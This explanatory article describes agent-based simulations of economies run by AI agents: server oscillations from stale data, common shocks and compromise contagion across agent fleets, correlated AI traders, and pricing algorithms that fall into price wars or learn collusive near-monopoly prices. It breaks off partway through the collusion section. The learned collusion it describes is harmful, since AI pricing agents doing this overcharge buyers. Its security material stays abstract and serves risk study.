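# Agent-based models of economies and societies populated by AI agents

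## What is an agent-based model of an economy of AI agents?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation that represents individual decision-makers, their rules and their interactions. At each time step, the agents act on what they observe, and the modeller records what happens to the whole system. Prices, queues and crashes result from the agents' separate actions, not from an equation that fixes the total in advance. Computer scientists usually call these programs multi-agent systems, and ecologists call them individual-based models. The idea dates from the late 1950s, when several groups of economists began simulating households and firms on computers. In the newer models discussed here, the agents represent AI systems that trade, set prices, produce goods or share resources.

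The best-known early example is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation from the 1960s, which he first worked out by moving coins around a chessboard. Axtell and Farmer's survey, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, includes a version with households of two colours on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. A household is content if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour. Otherwise, it moves to a square where it would be content. The households end up in large single-coloured blocks, although none of them prefers a segregated town.

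### Why anyone simulates

Schelling's households show on a small scale why people worry about large numbers of AI agents. A collective failure is a harmful outcome for the whole population that nobody could predict by testing any single agent alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, warns that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) adds that every agent can be competent at its own objective while the aggregate is inefficient, biased or unstable. At the end of 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reported that there were still few evaluations or benchmarks for AI systems in groups.

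An agent-based model lets researchers study how AI agents interact without releasing them into a real economy. Running ten thousand untested trading agents on a working exchange would be too risky, and a single crash there would not reveal its cause. Finding the cause requires rerunning the same day with one factor removed. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, points out that such a rerun is ethically and practically impossible with a human society, whereas an experimenter can switch the properties of AI agents on and off one at a time. The results describe the simulated agents, and they apply to real ones only to the extent that real agents follow the rules the model assumes.

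### The parts of a model

In *Quantitative agent-based models*, Farmer (2025) describes three steps: choosing the essential agents and giving each a way to make decisions, reproducing the relevant institutions in software, and simulating the interactions over time. Building an agent-based model requires a definite choice about each of the following.

An agent has a state, which is the information the program stores about it, such as its cash, its stock of goods and the price it charges. It also has a behaviour rule, which determines what it does in response to what it observes. Axtell and Farmer's example is "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds target levels". The modeller must also decide which agents interact. In much of standard economics, everyone faces the same price and deals with no one in particular, but an agent-based model can place agents on a network, so that a rumour or an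 unpaid debt passes from neighbour to neighbour. The agents also have an environment, which might include the capacity of a machine or the procedure an exchange uses to match buyers with sellers.

The order in which agents update can determine a model's result. Under synchronous updating, all agents choose at the same moment, without knowing what the others are choosing. Under asynchronous updating, they act one at a time, and each action changes the situation the next agent faces. *Physics of Agents* (2026) includes both versions of an experiment in which 32 AI agents repeatedly answer questions and send their answers to their neighbours. In the synchronous version, every agent reads the messages from the previous round. In the asynchronous version, agents with later turns read the new messages from those that went before them.

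Axtell and Farmer describe the usual ways to update agents one at a time. The program may activate every agent once per period in a shuffled order; it may draw an agent at random for each turn, so that some act twice in a period and others not at all; or it may give each agent its own clock with random waiting times. They advise against updating all agents at once, because doing so can produce meaningless patterns and because people do not all act at the same moment. They also concede that there are almost no data on when real agents act. Their advice may fit software less well than people, because programs that all poll the same feed on the hour do act together.

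The last item is the random seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generator. Two runs with the same seed and the same starting state are normally identical.

Readers can check a model only if they know all these choices, so many modellers use a standard description called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) divides it into seven elements. One of these must state which entities do what, in what order, and when the program updates their states. *Jevolution* (2026), a framework for studying groups of AI agents in a simulated ecology, follows this format and reports that the order in which the program updates rabbits and wolves can affect the course of a run.

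### One hundred agents and two servers

A small model shows how much the order can matter. One hundred AI agents each send one job per step to server A or server B. An agent's state is the server it currently uses. Its rule is that whenever it reconsiders, it looks at the loads from one step ago and chooses the server that had fewer jobs. If the loads were equal, a coin toss decides which server counts as emptier. The agents never communicate; they affect each other only through the loads.

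Suppose the loads start at 60 on A and 40 on B, and all agents reconsider at every step. All hundred agents read that B had fewer jobs and choose it, so the loads become 0 and 100. At the next step they all find A empty and choose A. The loads then alternate between 0/100 and 100/0 forever. A tester who showed one agent a 60/40 split would not discover this problem, because the agent would pass the test by picking the server with fewer jobs.

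Now let only a share *p* of the agents, drawn at random, reconsider at each step. Write *h* for the load on the busier server. On average *ph* of its agents leave and nobody arrives from the other side, so it keeps (1 − *p*)*h* jobs and the other server has 100 − (1 − *p*)*h*. From 60/40 with *p* = 0.1, server A falls to 54 and then to 48.6, at which point B is the busier one with 51.4. From then on the two servers change places at every step, and the load on the busier one goes from *h* to 100 − (1 − *p*)*h*. It stops changing when

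*h* = 100 − (1 − *p*)*h*, which gives *h* = 100/(2 − *p*).

Each step shrinks the distance from this value by the factor 1 − *p*, so the peak always settles there, whatever the starting split.

| Share *p* that reconsiders at each step | Settled load on the busier server |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.6 |
| 1/3 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 100 |

If each server can process 60 jobs per step, the total capacity of 120 is enough for the hundred jobs. The servers then keep up as long as *p* is at most one third. At *p* = 1, one server gets all 100 jobs and leaves 40 undone at every step, while the other stands idle. Fully asynchronous updating does better still. If the agents act one by one and see the current loads, ten of them move, the split reaches 50/50, and after that neither server ever has more than 51 jobs. The agents and their preference for the emptier server are the same in every case,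 and only the timing differs, including how old an agent's information is when it acts.

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg described similar systems in 1988, in which populations of programs choose resources using out-of-date information. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), the loads in these systems can be stable, oscillating or chaotic, and Huberman and Hogg later found an adaptive strategy that removes the instability. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) recounts a similar result for the minority game, in which an agent gains by being on the less crowded side: when agents reason alike, the system swings between over-use and under-use. Many AI agents may run on the same underlying model, which would give them a particular reason to reason alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) suggests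 that such agents might interpret a shared message in the same way, which would link decisions that look separate. In the server model, a broadcast that makes every agent reconsider at once pushes *p* towards 1.

### From one run to a result

With *p* = 1 and an uneven start, the server model involves no chance, so one run is enough. With *p* = 0.1, the program randomly chooses which agents reconsider. The number that leave the busier server averages about five, with a standard deviation of about two, so every seed produces a different path. The formula gives 52.6 jobs on the busier server because it assumes that exactly the average number of agents move at each step. Over many steps and seeds, the busier server carries slightly more, about 53 jobs, because at some steps too few agents leave to make the other server busier.

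Axtell and Farmer describe a single run as a sufficiency theorem, because it shows that particular starting states and behaviours are enough to produce a particular end state. It does not show how common that end state is. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) warn that a published result may occur only once in a thousand runs, and nobody would know unless the modeller ran the program many times. The modeller therefore varies the random seed and reports the distribution of outcomes.

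Johnson's experiment illustrates the usual practice. Seven small language models compete for a resource of limited capacity over 500 rounds. Johnson discards the first 50 rounds as a warm-up, because the starting conditions still affect the results, and repeats each set-up with 20 seeds. He then reports the mean and its standard error, which is the standard deviation across seeds divided by the square root of the number of seeds. Two of the set-ups use the same 20 seeds so that he can compare them seed by seed.

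The number of runs a model needs, each with a different random seed, depends on the question. Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin list choosing the number of runs, the length of the warm-up and the length of each run among the practical problems that every analyst of such a model faces. *How Many Times Should One Run a Computational Simulation?* recommends power analysis, which calculates how many runs give a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Twenty runs may estimate an average well and still miss a rare crash. If a crash occurs in one run out of a thousand, 20 runs have a 2% chance of including one, and it takes about 3,000 runs to reach 95%. Extra runs take little effort, and an analyst who keeps adding them can make almost any difference between two set-ups statistically significant, however small, so the size of the difference matters more than the significance test.

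### People or AI systems, and where the rules come from

In most agent-based models in economics, the agents represent people or firms run by people. This is often still true when the agents run on language models, since many researchers use language models to imitate humans. Johnson distinguishes his work from theirs because his agents represent AI software competing for real resources. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) likewise studies how AI agents produce and exchange when they need energy to keep operating, rather than how closely they copy human strategies. Modellers can use household surveys to test whether simulated households behave realistically, but they have to test a model of AI agents against the behaviour of deployed AI systems.

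Hadfield and Koh argue against simply taking an existing model of people and renaming the agents. They acknowledge the appeal, because some experiments find that language models behave much like textbook economic agents or share human biases. But the evidence on AI behaviour is thin and goes out of date quickly, small differences between humans and AI agents can grow large once many of them interact, and developers cannot be sure what goal a trained system pursues. Lee and colleagues define AI societies more narrowly than most. They exclude conventional trading algorithms because those programs execute strategies that a firm fixed beforehand, so a market of them is a society of firms. That seems a fair point about autonomy, but the distinction matters little for predicting a crash, since a market of such programs can crash too.

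A behaviour rule for an AI agent comes from one of three sources. One is the modeller, who can write the rule by hand. Farmer suggests starting with the obvious rule if there is one, asking experts, or studying data on similar decisions. In his example, a house seller asks for about 5% more than comparable houses sold for, then cuts the price by about 10% if the house has not sold after a month or so. A hand-written rule is easy to inspect, and the server model uses one.

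The rule can also come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In Q-learning, a simple form, the agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The modeller chooses the reward and the training conditions but may not foresee the resulting rule. Server agents trained this way might learn to expect the stampede and stay put.

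A language model can also generate each action from a written description of the agent's situation. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) uses this method with 100 agents who together sustain a town's economy over simulated weeks. Such agents may closely resemble the systems that firms deploy, but their decision rules aren't written out for anyone to read.

An agent's behaviour can come from several sources at once. In Johnson's experiment, a language model forecasts demand, a numerical "disposition" determines how far the agent follows or opposes that forecast, and a simple learning mechanism adjusts the disposition. In his most elaborate set-up, the agents also form tribes through a mechanism he wrote himself, and he leaves open whether real devices would form groups without it.

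### Four terms for judging a model

Calibration means choosing a model's parameter values so that its inputs or outputs match data. In the server model, one could measure *p* from the logs of real agents, or adjust it until the simulated swings match the recorded ones.

Verification means checking that the program does what its author intended. For example, a server program that starts at 60/40 with *p* = 1 should print 0/100 and then 100/0, and any other output means the program contains a mistake.

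Validation means checking that the model represents the real system well enough for a stated purpose. Galán and colleagues stress that a program can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, the server program may run flawlessly even though real agents pay a fee to switch and so rarely move.

A stylised fact is a regularity in data that modellers expect a model to reproduce. In financial markets the standard ones are heavy tails (extreme price moves are far more frequent than a bell curve implies) and volatility clustering (large moves follow large moves). *AIvilization v0* (2026) notes that economists judge a synthetic market's realism partly by whether it reproduces these facts. Simulations run on language models have no comparably settled test. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg that identifies validation as the weak point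 of such work. In response, it uses two independent validators and a ledger in which money never appears or vanishes. A balanced ledger rules out bookkeeping errors, but it doesn't show that AI agents in a real town would spend the money in the same way.

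## What collective failures have such models predicted?

Modellers have simulated overloaded machines, losses that strike a whole fleet of agents at once, deeper market falls, security compromises that spread from agent to agent, and groups that never reach agreement. Nearly all of these results are possibility proofs, which show that a failure can follow from stated assumptions but not how likely that failure is. The assumption that produces a failure therefore matters as much as the numerical results.

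### Delay

In the late 1980s, Huberman and Hogg worked with Jeffrey Kephart on how delay affects populations of programs like the server agents. They called these populations computational ecosystems. Each program reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average *α* times per unit of time, using information that is *τ* old. Write *f* for the share of programs on server A, and *g* for the probability that a program picks A when it reconsiders. Then

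*df*/*dt* = *α*[*g*(*f*(*t* − *τ*)) − *f*(*t*)].

The share on A moves towards the share that programs would want if the old loads were still correct.

Suppose the two servers are identical, so that the loads balance at *f* = ½. Let *b* measure how sharply programs react: if A looks one percentage point too full, a program that reconsiders becomes *b* points less likely to choose it. A small imbalance *x* then follows *dx*/*dt* = −*α*[*x*(*t*) + *b x*(*t* − *τ*)]. If *b* is 1 or less, the imbalance always dies out. If *b* is greater than 1, it dies out only while the delay stays below

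*τ*<sub>c</sub> = arccos(−1/*b*) / (*α*√(*b*² − 1)).

For programs that reconsider every ten seconds on average, this limit is about 12 seconds when *b* = 2 and 1.7 seconds when *b* = 10. Programs that react more strongly to small differences need fresher data. The server agents always chose the emptier machine, however small the difference, which corresponds to an infinite *b*, so any delay kept their loads swinging.

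With two servers and one fixed delay, the loads swing regularly if extra users always make a server less attractive. If extra users make a server more attractive up to a point and less attractive beyond it, the loads can become chaotic, so that a tiny change at the start soon alters how they develop. For example, programs on one machine might gain from sharing data until the machine fills up. In both cases the programs treat old loads as current ones, and a rule that corrected for the age of the data could remove the failure.

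### One model behind many agents

Delay can destabilise agents that share only a data feed. Agents that run on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that many products depend on, also share its faults. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask whether using more of these agents spreads the risk.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an agent's harm in one episode has two parts. One comes from an accident of its own and averages 0.15. The other comes from a common shock, such as a bad update or a jailbreak that works on every copy, which occurs in 3% of episodes and adds 1 to every agent's harm. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.18. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which here is the average harm in the worst 5% of episodes.

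As the fleet grows, the separate accidents average out to 0.15. The common shock does not average out, because it hits everyone in the same episode. The worst 5% of episodes include all the 3% in which the shock occurs, so the expected shortfall is

0.03/0.05 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75.

The number of agents does not appear in this sum. In a simulation with up to 2,048 agents, the figure settled at 0.752, but without the common shock it falls towards 0.15. The result depends on the shock reaching every agent with full force. If it reached only half the fleet, the limit would fall to 0.45. The monograph's numbers are all illustrative, so 0.75 is not an estimate for any real fleet.

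Nagaraj and Lee find that stronger review of agents' actions makes no difference to irreversible harm, because their model assumes that review happens after the action. They concede that review that blocked some actions in advance would lower the risk.

Giving every agent a different model may not be enough either. Nagaraj and Lee also let each agent's harm rise with the average harm of its peers, by a fraction *λ*. The fleet's average harm is then 0.15/(1 − *λ*). If *λ* is 0.2 in calm periods and 0.8 in a crisis, average harm jumps from 0.19 to 0.75, even though no two agents have the same model or suffer the same accident. The jump requires agents to follow each other more closely under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, against 46–51% for human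 professionals. Instructions to maximise profit did lead the models to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, but no experiment has yet tested them under stress.

### Traders that make the same mistake

A shared error does more damage if the world then changes to fit it. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a market in which this happens. The simulation contains 500 institutional investors, 1,000 noise traders (who trade for reasons unrelated to value), and a market maker who moves the price in response to orders. It runs for 5,040 periods, about 20 years of trading days.

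Each institutional investor receives an estimate of an asset's true value, then buys if the estimate is above the price and sells if it is below. Human investors' errors are independent, while AI investors' errors share a component with weight *ρ*, which represents similar training data and designs. After each period, the asset's true value moves a fraction *β* of the way towards its price. For example, a low share price might raise a company's borrowing costs and so make the company worth less.

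From a simplified version of this market, Meng and Chen derive the strength of the loop:

*r* = (AI share × *ρ* × *β*) / price impact,

where price impact is how far an order of a given size moves the price. An initial error returns as *r* times itself, then *r*² times, and so on, so the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). They put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives multipliers of 1.18 and 1.54. Losses in extreme events would then be 18% to 54% larger than in a market without AI traders. These figures come from the formula and not from the 500 simulated institutions.

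Meng and Chen estimate two of the four inputs from Form 13F, the quarterly list of holdings that large investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their data cover 99.5 million holdings by 10,957 managers. They infer an AI share of 0.70 from the trend towards similar portfolios, rather than from a count of managers who use AI. Average similarity rose only from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in the years to 2022, on a scale where 1 means identical portfolios. Portfolios can also converge for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds, although Meng and Chen report checks that account for passive investing.

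The estimate of *ρ* comes from comparing the returns of pairs of managers. In the model, subtracting one AI investor's signal from another's cancels their common error, and the variance of the difference is 1 − *ρ*² times that of a human pair. The returns of AI pairs differed by 36% less than those of other pairs. Setting 1 − *ρ*² = 0.64 gives *ρ* = 0.60. This step assumes that the private errors of people and AI systems are equally large, and that similar returns reflect similar mistakes rather than, say, similar investment styles.

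Meng and Chen estimate the feedback strength *β* from prices and analysts' consensus forecasts, not from fund filings. They measure how much of the gap between prices and the values implied by those forecasts persists from one period to the next, which gives 0.28. They acknowledge that a gap can also persist because investors are learning rationally, without price affecting value. If *β* were 0, *r* would be zero and the multiplier exactly 1, so there would be no amplification.

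Meng and Chen give no value for price impact in their main text. The other three estimates multiply to 0.118, so the published range for *r* requires a price impact between about 0.34 and 0.78. In their equations, price impact falls as the AI share rises, because the market maker can partly predict correlated orders. They call this a loss of market depth, but they define price impact as the inverse of depth, so a lower price impact means a deeper market. Their formula therefore strengthens the loop as each order moves the price less, when one would expect the loop to weaken. Their claim that *r* grows faster than the AI share depends on the price-impact term.

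The simulation cannot settle the matter because its market maker follows a different rule, raising price impact after volatile periods. The largest fall from a peak grew from 13.8%, with an AI share of 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.3, to 39.8%, with a share of 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.7. When the institutions chose whether to adopt AI, the share rose from 0.1 and stopped at about 0.4, well below the 0.70 used in the formula.

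Meng and Chen use the term "out-of-sample validation" for part of this exercise, in which they run the program with settings that the formula does not cover, such as new regulations. The term usually means checking a model's predictions against data that played no part in building it, which these runs do not do. The runs do produce testable claims. In the simulation, rules that slow down trading made extreme losses worse, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. The shift to AI took about 8 simulated years and its reversal more than 15, because Meng and Chen assume that people lose skill while they rely on AI.

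### Contagion

A common shock reaches all agents at once, but a compromise can also start with one agent and spread through shared tools, passwords or messages. Nagaraj and Lee model this spread on a random network in which each agent has *c* links on average and a compromised agent infects each neighbour with probability *q*. The outcome depends on the branching ratio *R* = *cq*, which is roughly the number of further agents that each compromised agent infects. A compromise can spread widely if *R* is above 1 and tends to die out if *R* is below 1.

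Take 1,000 agents with four links each on average. If *q* = 0.2, then *R* = 0.8, and one compromised agent leads on average to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 compromised agents in total. Above the threshold, an outbreak may still die out early, but if it takes off it reaches a share *S* of the fleet. An agent escapes only if none of its links brings the compromise from an infected neighbour. The expected number of such links is *RS*, and the chance of having none is *e*<sup>−*RS*</sup>, so

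*S* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*RS*</sup>.

For *R* = 1.2 the solution is *S* = 0.314. The chance that an outbreak takes off from a random agent is also *S*.

| Chance of infection per link | Branching ratio | Result of one initial compromise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | About 5 agents on average |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 31% chance of a large outbreak, reaching about 314 agents |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 80% chance of a large outbreak, reaching about 797 agents |

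Raising the chance of infection from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore turns a local problem into one that may spread to almost a third of the fleet. Simulations by Nagaraj and Lee with 4,000 agents closely match the equation.

They also show that dividing the fleet into isolated blocks limits the damage. With *R* = 2 and four blocks of 250 agents, an outbreak that starts in one block reaches at most about 199 agents, though an attacker who can start outbreaks in all four blocks at once can exceed that limit. This calculation assumes that each agent still has four links inside its own block. If the operator cuts the links between blocks without replacing them, about one link per agent remains, *R* falls to 0.5, and the average outbreak involves two agents.

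An operator who checks only technical links may miss a second route, in which a compromised agent persuades another to act. Suppose the technical links give a ratio of 0.8 and persuasion gives 0.4. Nagaraj and Lee add them to get 1.2, which is above the threshold. The sum is correct only if an agent that was merely persuaded can also spread the technical compromise. If it can only persuade other agents, the larger ratio, 0.8, determines the outcome, and the outbreak dies out.

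### Norms that fail to spread

Highly connected agents help a compromise spread when a single contact is enough, but they may hinder the spread of a habit that agents adopt only after several others have. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose that this hindrance is why large societies of AI agents fail to coordinate. They first examine Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, where 93.5% of posts received no reply. A few busy agents dominate its discussions. On an index of equality within groups, where 1 means that all members are equally active across the network, Moltbook scores 0.41 and a conference with face-to-face meetings scores 0.69.

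A set of 1,040 simulations tested whether the structure of interaction causes the failure. Each ran for 500 rounds with 100 agents, some of which had adopted a norm before the start. The simulations combined four ways of grouping agents with 13 starting shares of adopters, using 20 random seeds for each combination. In pairs, an agent that met an adopter took up the norm with probability 0.05. In groups of three or five, an agent took it up for certain if all the other members were adopters, and with probability 0.3 if only a majority were.

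When 5% of agents started with the norm, it spread to about 91% of agents in pairs, but only 1.6% in groups of three and 0.3% in groups of five. When 15% started with it, it spread to 97% in groups of three. The critical starting share was about 10% for groups of three and 15% for groups of five. A small difference in the starting share could therefore determine whether nearly all agents adopted the norm or almost none did.

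These results do not follow from the rules Lu and colleagues describe. Under those rules, agents never drop the norm, so adoption could not fall from 5% to 1.6%. The norm should also spread about as quickly in groups of three as in pairs at the start. With five adopters among 100 agents, the chance that both of an agent's companions in a group of three are adopters is about 0.2%. Each agent joins about four groups per round, so its chance of adopting the norm in a round is about 0.8%. In the paired version, an agent has about three meetings per round, each with a 5% chance of involving an adopter, who then has a 5% chance of persuading it. This also comes to about 0.8%. The program may include a step in which agents abandon the norm, but Lu and colleagues do not describe one.

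The 1,040 runs vary the group size and the adoption rule, but none contains a hub, so they cannot show that dominant agents prevent coordination. Lu and colleagues account for hubs in a separate formula that combines four measures of network structure. From it, they calculate that a norm would need more than 30% initial adopters to spread on Moltbook. They compare this threshold with the platform's 6.5% reply rate, but that rate measures how many posts get replies, not how many agents hold a norm.

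A further experiment with 22 language models did include hubs. The equality index was nearly the same for every model, which is unsurprising because the experimenters decided who talked to whom. But under identical conditions, adoption of the norm ranged from almost none with one model to almost complete with others. This is hard to reconcile with the experimenters' claim that connections matter more than the agents themselves.

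When a norm fails to spread, that is a collective failure only if the norm is useful, and the same network could also keep harmful norms from spreading.

### Competition for a fixed resource

People and AI systems may also compete for the same machines, energy or capital. In *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, Qian and Liu (2025) divide a fixed stock of resources between people and AI. Their model has five versions. In the first, people work alone. The second adds AI as a helper, and the third adds a benefit from connections between AI agents. AI is an independent producer in the last two, without that benefit in the fourth and with it in the fifth.

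Qian and Liu predict gains rather than a failure. With Chinese data, AI helpers raise annual output after 20 years by 23%, from 9.03 to 11.14 trillion dollars. Connections between the agents add only 0.4% by then. Independent AI producers increase output much more, because the model sets their efficiency parameter at 481, compared with 90 for people.

To get the figure of 481, Qian and Liu calculate human efficiency from China's output in 2010 and hold it constant. They credit AI with all the 2019 output that this leaves unexplained, about 5.9 of 14.56 trillion dollars. This is implausible because it attributes nine years of gains from better education, management and ordinary technology to 100 million AI agents, at a time when few such systems existed.

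Qian and Liu's framework, which they call agent-based, has no individual agents that observe and act. Equations determine total output directly, and everyone within a group receives the same resources. Firms cannot fail and machines cannot become overloaded, so the model could not have revealed a collective failure like that of the servers. It does include a conflict over how resources are shared. If independent AI producers receive half of all resources, human output falls by 25%, even though total output grows. In the version with AI helpers, total output is highest when people keep 76% of the resources.

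### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | Where it appears | What limits the failure in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Server agents, computational ecosystems | Fresher data, weaker reactions, fewer agents moving at once |
| Common exposure | Fleet on one foundation model (Nagaraj and Lee) | Fewer agents that depend on the same model |
| Contagion | Linked agents (Nagaraj and Lee) | Fewer links, or a lower chance of infection per link |
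| Feedback | AI traders whose errors change real values (Meng and Chen) | Less similar signals, less reliance on AI |
| Competition for a resource | Server agents; people and AI producers (Qian and Liu) | More capacity, or a different division of it |

Simulated flash crashes and price wars between pricing programs also involve feedback. The failed norms that Lu and colleagues describe belong with contagion because they involve the same kind of threshold, though in their case the harm comes from staying below it.

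A remedy for one failure mechanism can be useless against another. Running agents on different models reduces their shared vulnerabilities, but they will still all rush to the same resource if they rely on the same outdated load data. Cutting links between agents limits the spread of a security compromise but may also stop them from agreeing on anything.

Records of when each agent failed would help an investigator identify the cause. A common shock hits linked and unlinked agents at the same time, while contagion reaches the neighbours of a failed agent first. Delay produces regular swings. In the computational-ecosystem equation, the swings that appear just above the critical delay repeat at intervals of two to four times the delay. Feedback through prices is harder to recognise, because linked and unlinked traders see the same price, and a fall amplified by AI traders can look much like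 one caused by bad news.

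## Do simulated pricing agents end in price wars or in collusion?

Simulations of pricing agents have produced both price wars and collusion, depending largely on the agents' behaviour rules. Around 2000, researchers at IBM predicted that automated sellers would undercut one another in endless price wars. Twenty years later, economists simulated sellers that learn by trial and error and warned that they could keep prices high without any agreement.

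### IBM's undercutting sellers

IBM's Information Economies project studied markets in which software agents buy and sell for their owners. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes one such agent that was already in use at the online shop Books.com. It automatically priced each book slightly below the lowest price at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders.

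In their main model, five sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each buyer's maximum price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A quarter of buyers look at one seller at random, a quarter compare two sellers, and half compare all five. A cartel would charge 0.5, which half of the buyers would accept, so each seller would earn 0.05 per buyer in the market.

Kephart and colleagues gave each seller one of three pricing rules. An equilibrium seller draws its price at random from a distribution calculated so that no seller can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. A short-sighted seller looks up its rivals' current prices and charges whatever earns the most until a rival changes its price. A trial-and-error seller has no information about buyers or rivals. It keeps moving its price in one direction until its profit falls, then reverses direction.

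Five short-sighted sellers undercut one another until the price fell to 0.0196, then raised it to 0.5 and started again. They still earned more than five equilibrium sellers, 0.0337 each compared with 0.0129, because the price was well above its minimum for much of each cycle. Five trial-and-error sellers earned the most, 0.0387 each, although they had the least information. But such a market would not last, because each owner could earn more by switching to the short-sighted rule, which leads to price wars. One short-sighted seller competing with four trial-and-error sellers earned 0.0690, while the others earned only 0.0225 each.

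### A price war in cents

A market with two sellers shows why the price falls and then jumps. Suppose the most that each of 1,000 buyers will pay is spread evenly between zero and one dollar. 250 buyers visit one seller at random, and the other 750 compare both. The cheaper seller then reaches 875 buyers and the more expensive one reaches 125. A seller charging 20 cents sells to 80% of the buyers it reaches. The sellers take turns changing their prices in whole cents.

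| Rival's price | Profit from undercutting by one cent | Profit from charging 50 cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cents | $218.7 | $125.0 |
| 20 cents | $134.7 | $31.3 |
| 10 cents | $71.7 | $31.3 |
| 5 cents | $33.6 | $31.3 |
| 4 cents | $25.5 | $31.3 |

Starting from 50 cents, the sellers make 46 cuts of one cent each. Once the price reaches 4 cents, the next seller earns more by giving up the buyers who compare prices and charging the rest 50 cents. Its rival then raises its price to 49 cents, and the undercutting starts again. Over a full cycle each seller averages about $90, compared with $125 in a cartel. That average matches the two-seller simulation by Kephart and colleagues, in which the average profit was 0.0892 per buyer.

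The cycle depends on how finely sellers can set prices. If they can only change prices in ten-cent steps, the price war stops at 20 cents. A seller whose rival charges 20 cents earns $80 by matching that price and $78.75 by cutting to 10 cents, so both stay at 20 cents.

The short-sighted rule also encourages sellers to race for speed, because if all of them use it, the one that changes its prices most often earns the most. Kephart and colleagues calculated that a large bookseller checking a million titles a day would send several hundred simultaneous requests to a price-comparison site, and that its competitors would then check even more often. Requests from sellers who never buy anything could overwhelm the site. The researchers suggested charging a fraction of a cent per request, which would make excessive checking unprofitable.

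*Shopbot Economics* (Kephart and Greenwald, 2001) treats its rules as instructions for future software rather than approximations of how people behave. A prediction from such a model therefore assumes that firms install the rule, but owners who lose money in a price war have a reason to install a different one.

### A little foresight

The IBM researchers also tested a Q-learning seller, which gave some weight to future profits, against a short-sighted one. While prices were high, the Q-learner undercut its rival as usual. But once the rival's price fell below about 0.196, the Q-learner cut its own price straight to 0.037. This made further undercutting unprofitable, so the rival raised its price back to 0.5, and the two sellers skipped the least profitable part of the price war. The Q-learner's average profit rose from 0.0892 to 0.1089, and its rival's rose to 0.1076.

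When both sellers used Q-learning with the same weight on the future, prices never fell below 0.44. The sellers earned 0.1254 and 0.1171, close to the 0.125 each would have earned in a cartel. Learning had almost ended the price war, which was good for the sellers but left buyers paying nearly the monopoly price. The learning never fully settled. Kephart and colleagues also found that a table with one entry for every combination of prices became impractical with three or more sellers.

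### Learning to punish price cuts

The later debate about collusion grew out of a similar experiment that tested more carefully what the algorithms had learned. Economists use the term "collusion" only for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out that high prices alone do not prove collusion, since a badly trained algorithm may not have learned that cutting its price would raise profits.

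Their algorithms keep a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the present and future profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. After charging that price, earning profit *π* and arriving in a new situation *s*′, the algorithm changes this one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *α* is the learning rate, *δ* is the weight on profits one period later, and the maximum is the highest estimate for any price *a*′ in the new situation. Suppose *α* = 0.15, *δ* = 0.95, and the old estimate is 6.0. If the firm earns 0.32 and the best estimate in the new situation is 6.4, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4) = 6.06.

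With probability *e*<sup>−*βt*</sup>, the algorithm ignores these estimates and picks a price at random. All prices are therefore random at the start, and random choices become rarer as the number of periods *t* grows.

In the basic market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. The share of customers who buy from firm *i* is

*q<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>4(2 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)</sup> / (*e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + *e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)</sup> + 1),

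where the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Firms that met only once would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. The algorithms choose from 15 prices between roughly 1.43 and 1.97, and they remember both firms' prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 table entries.

Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by the profit gain:

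*Δ* = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

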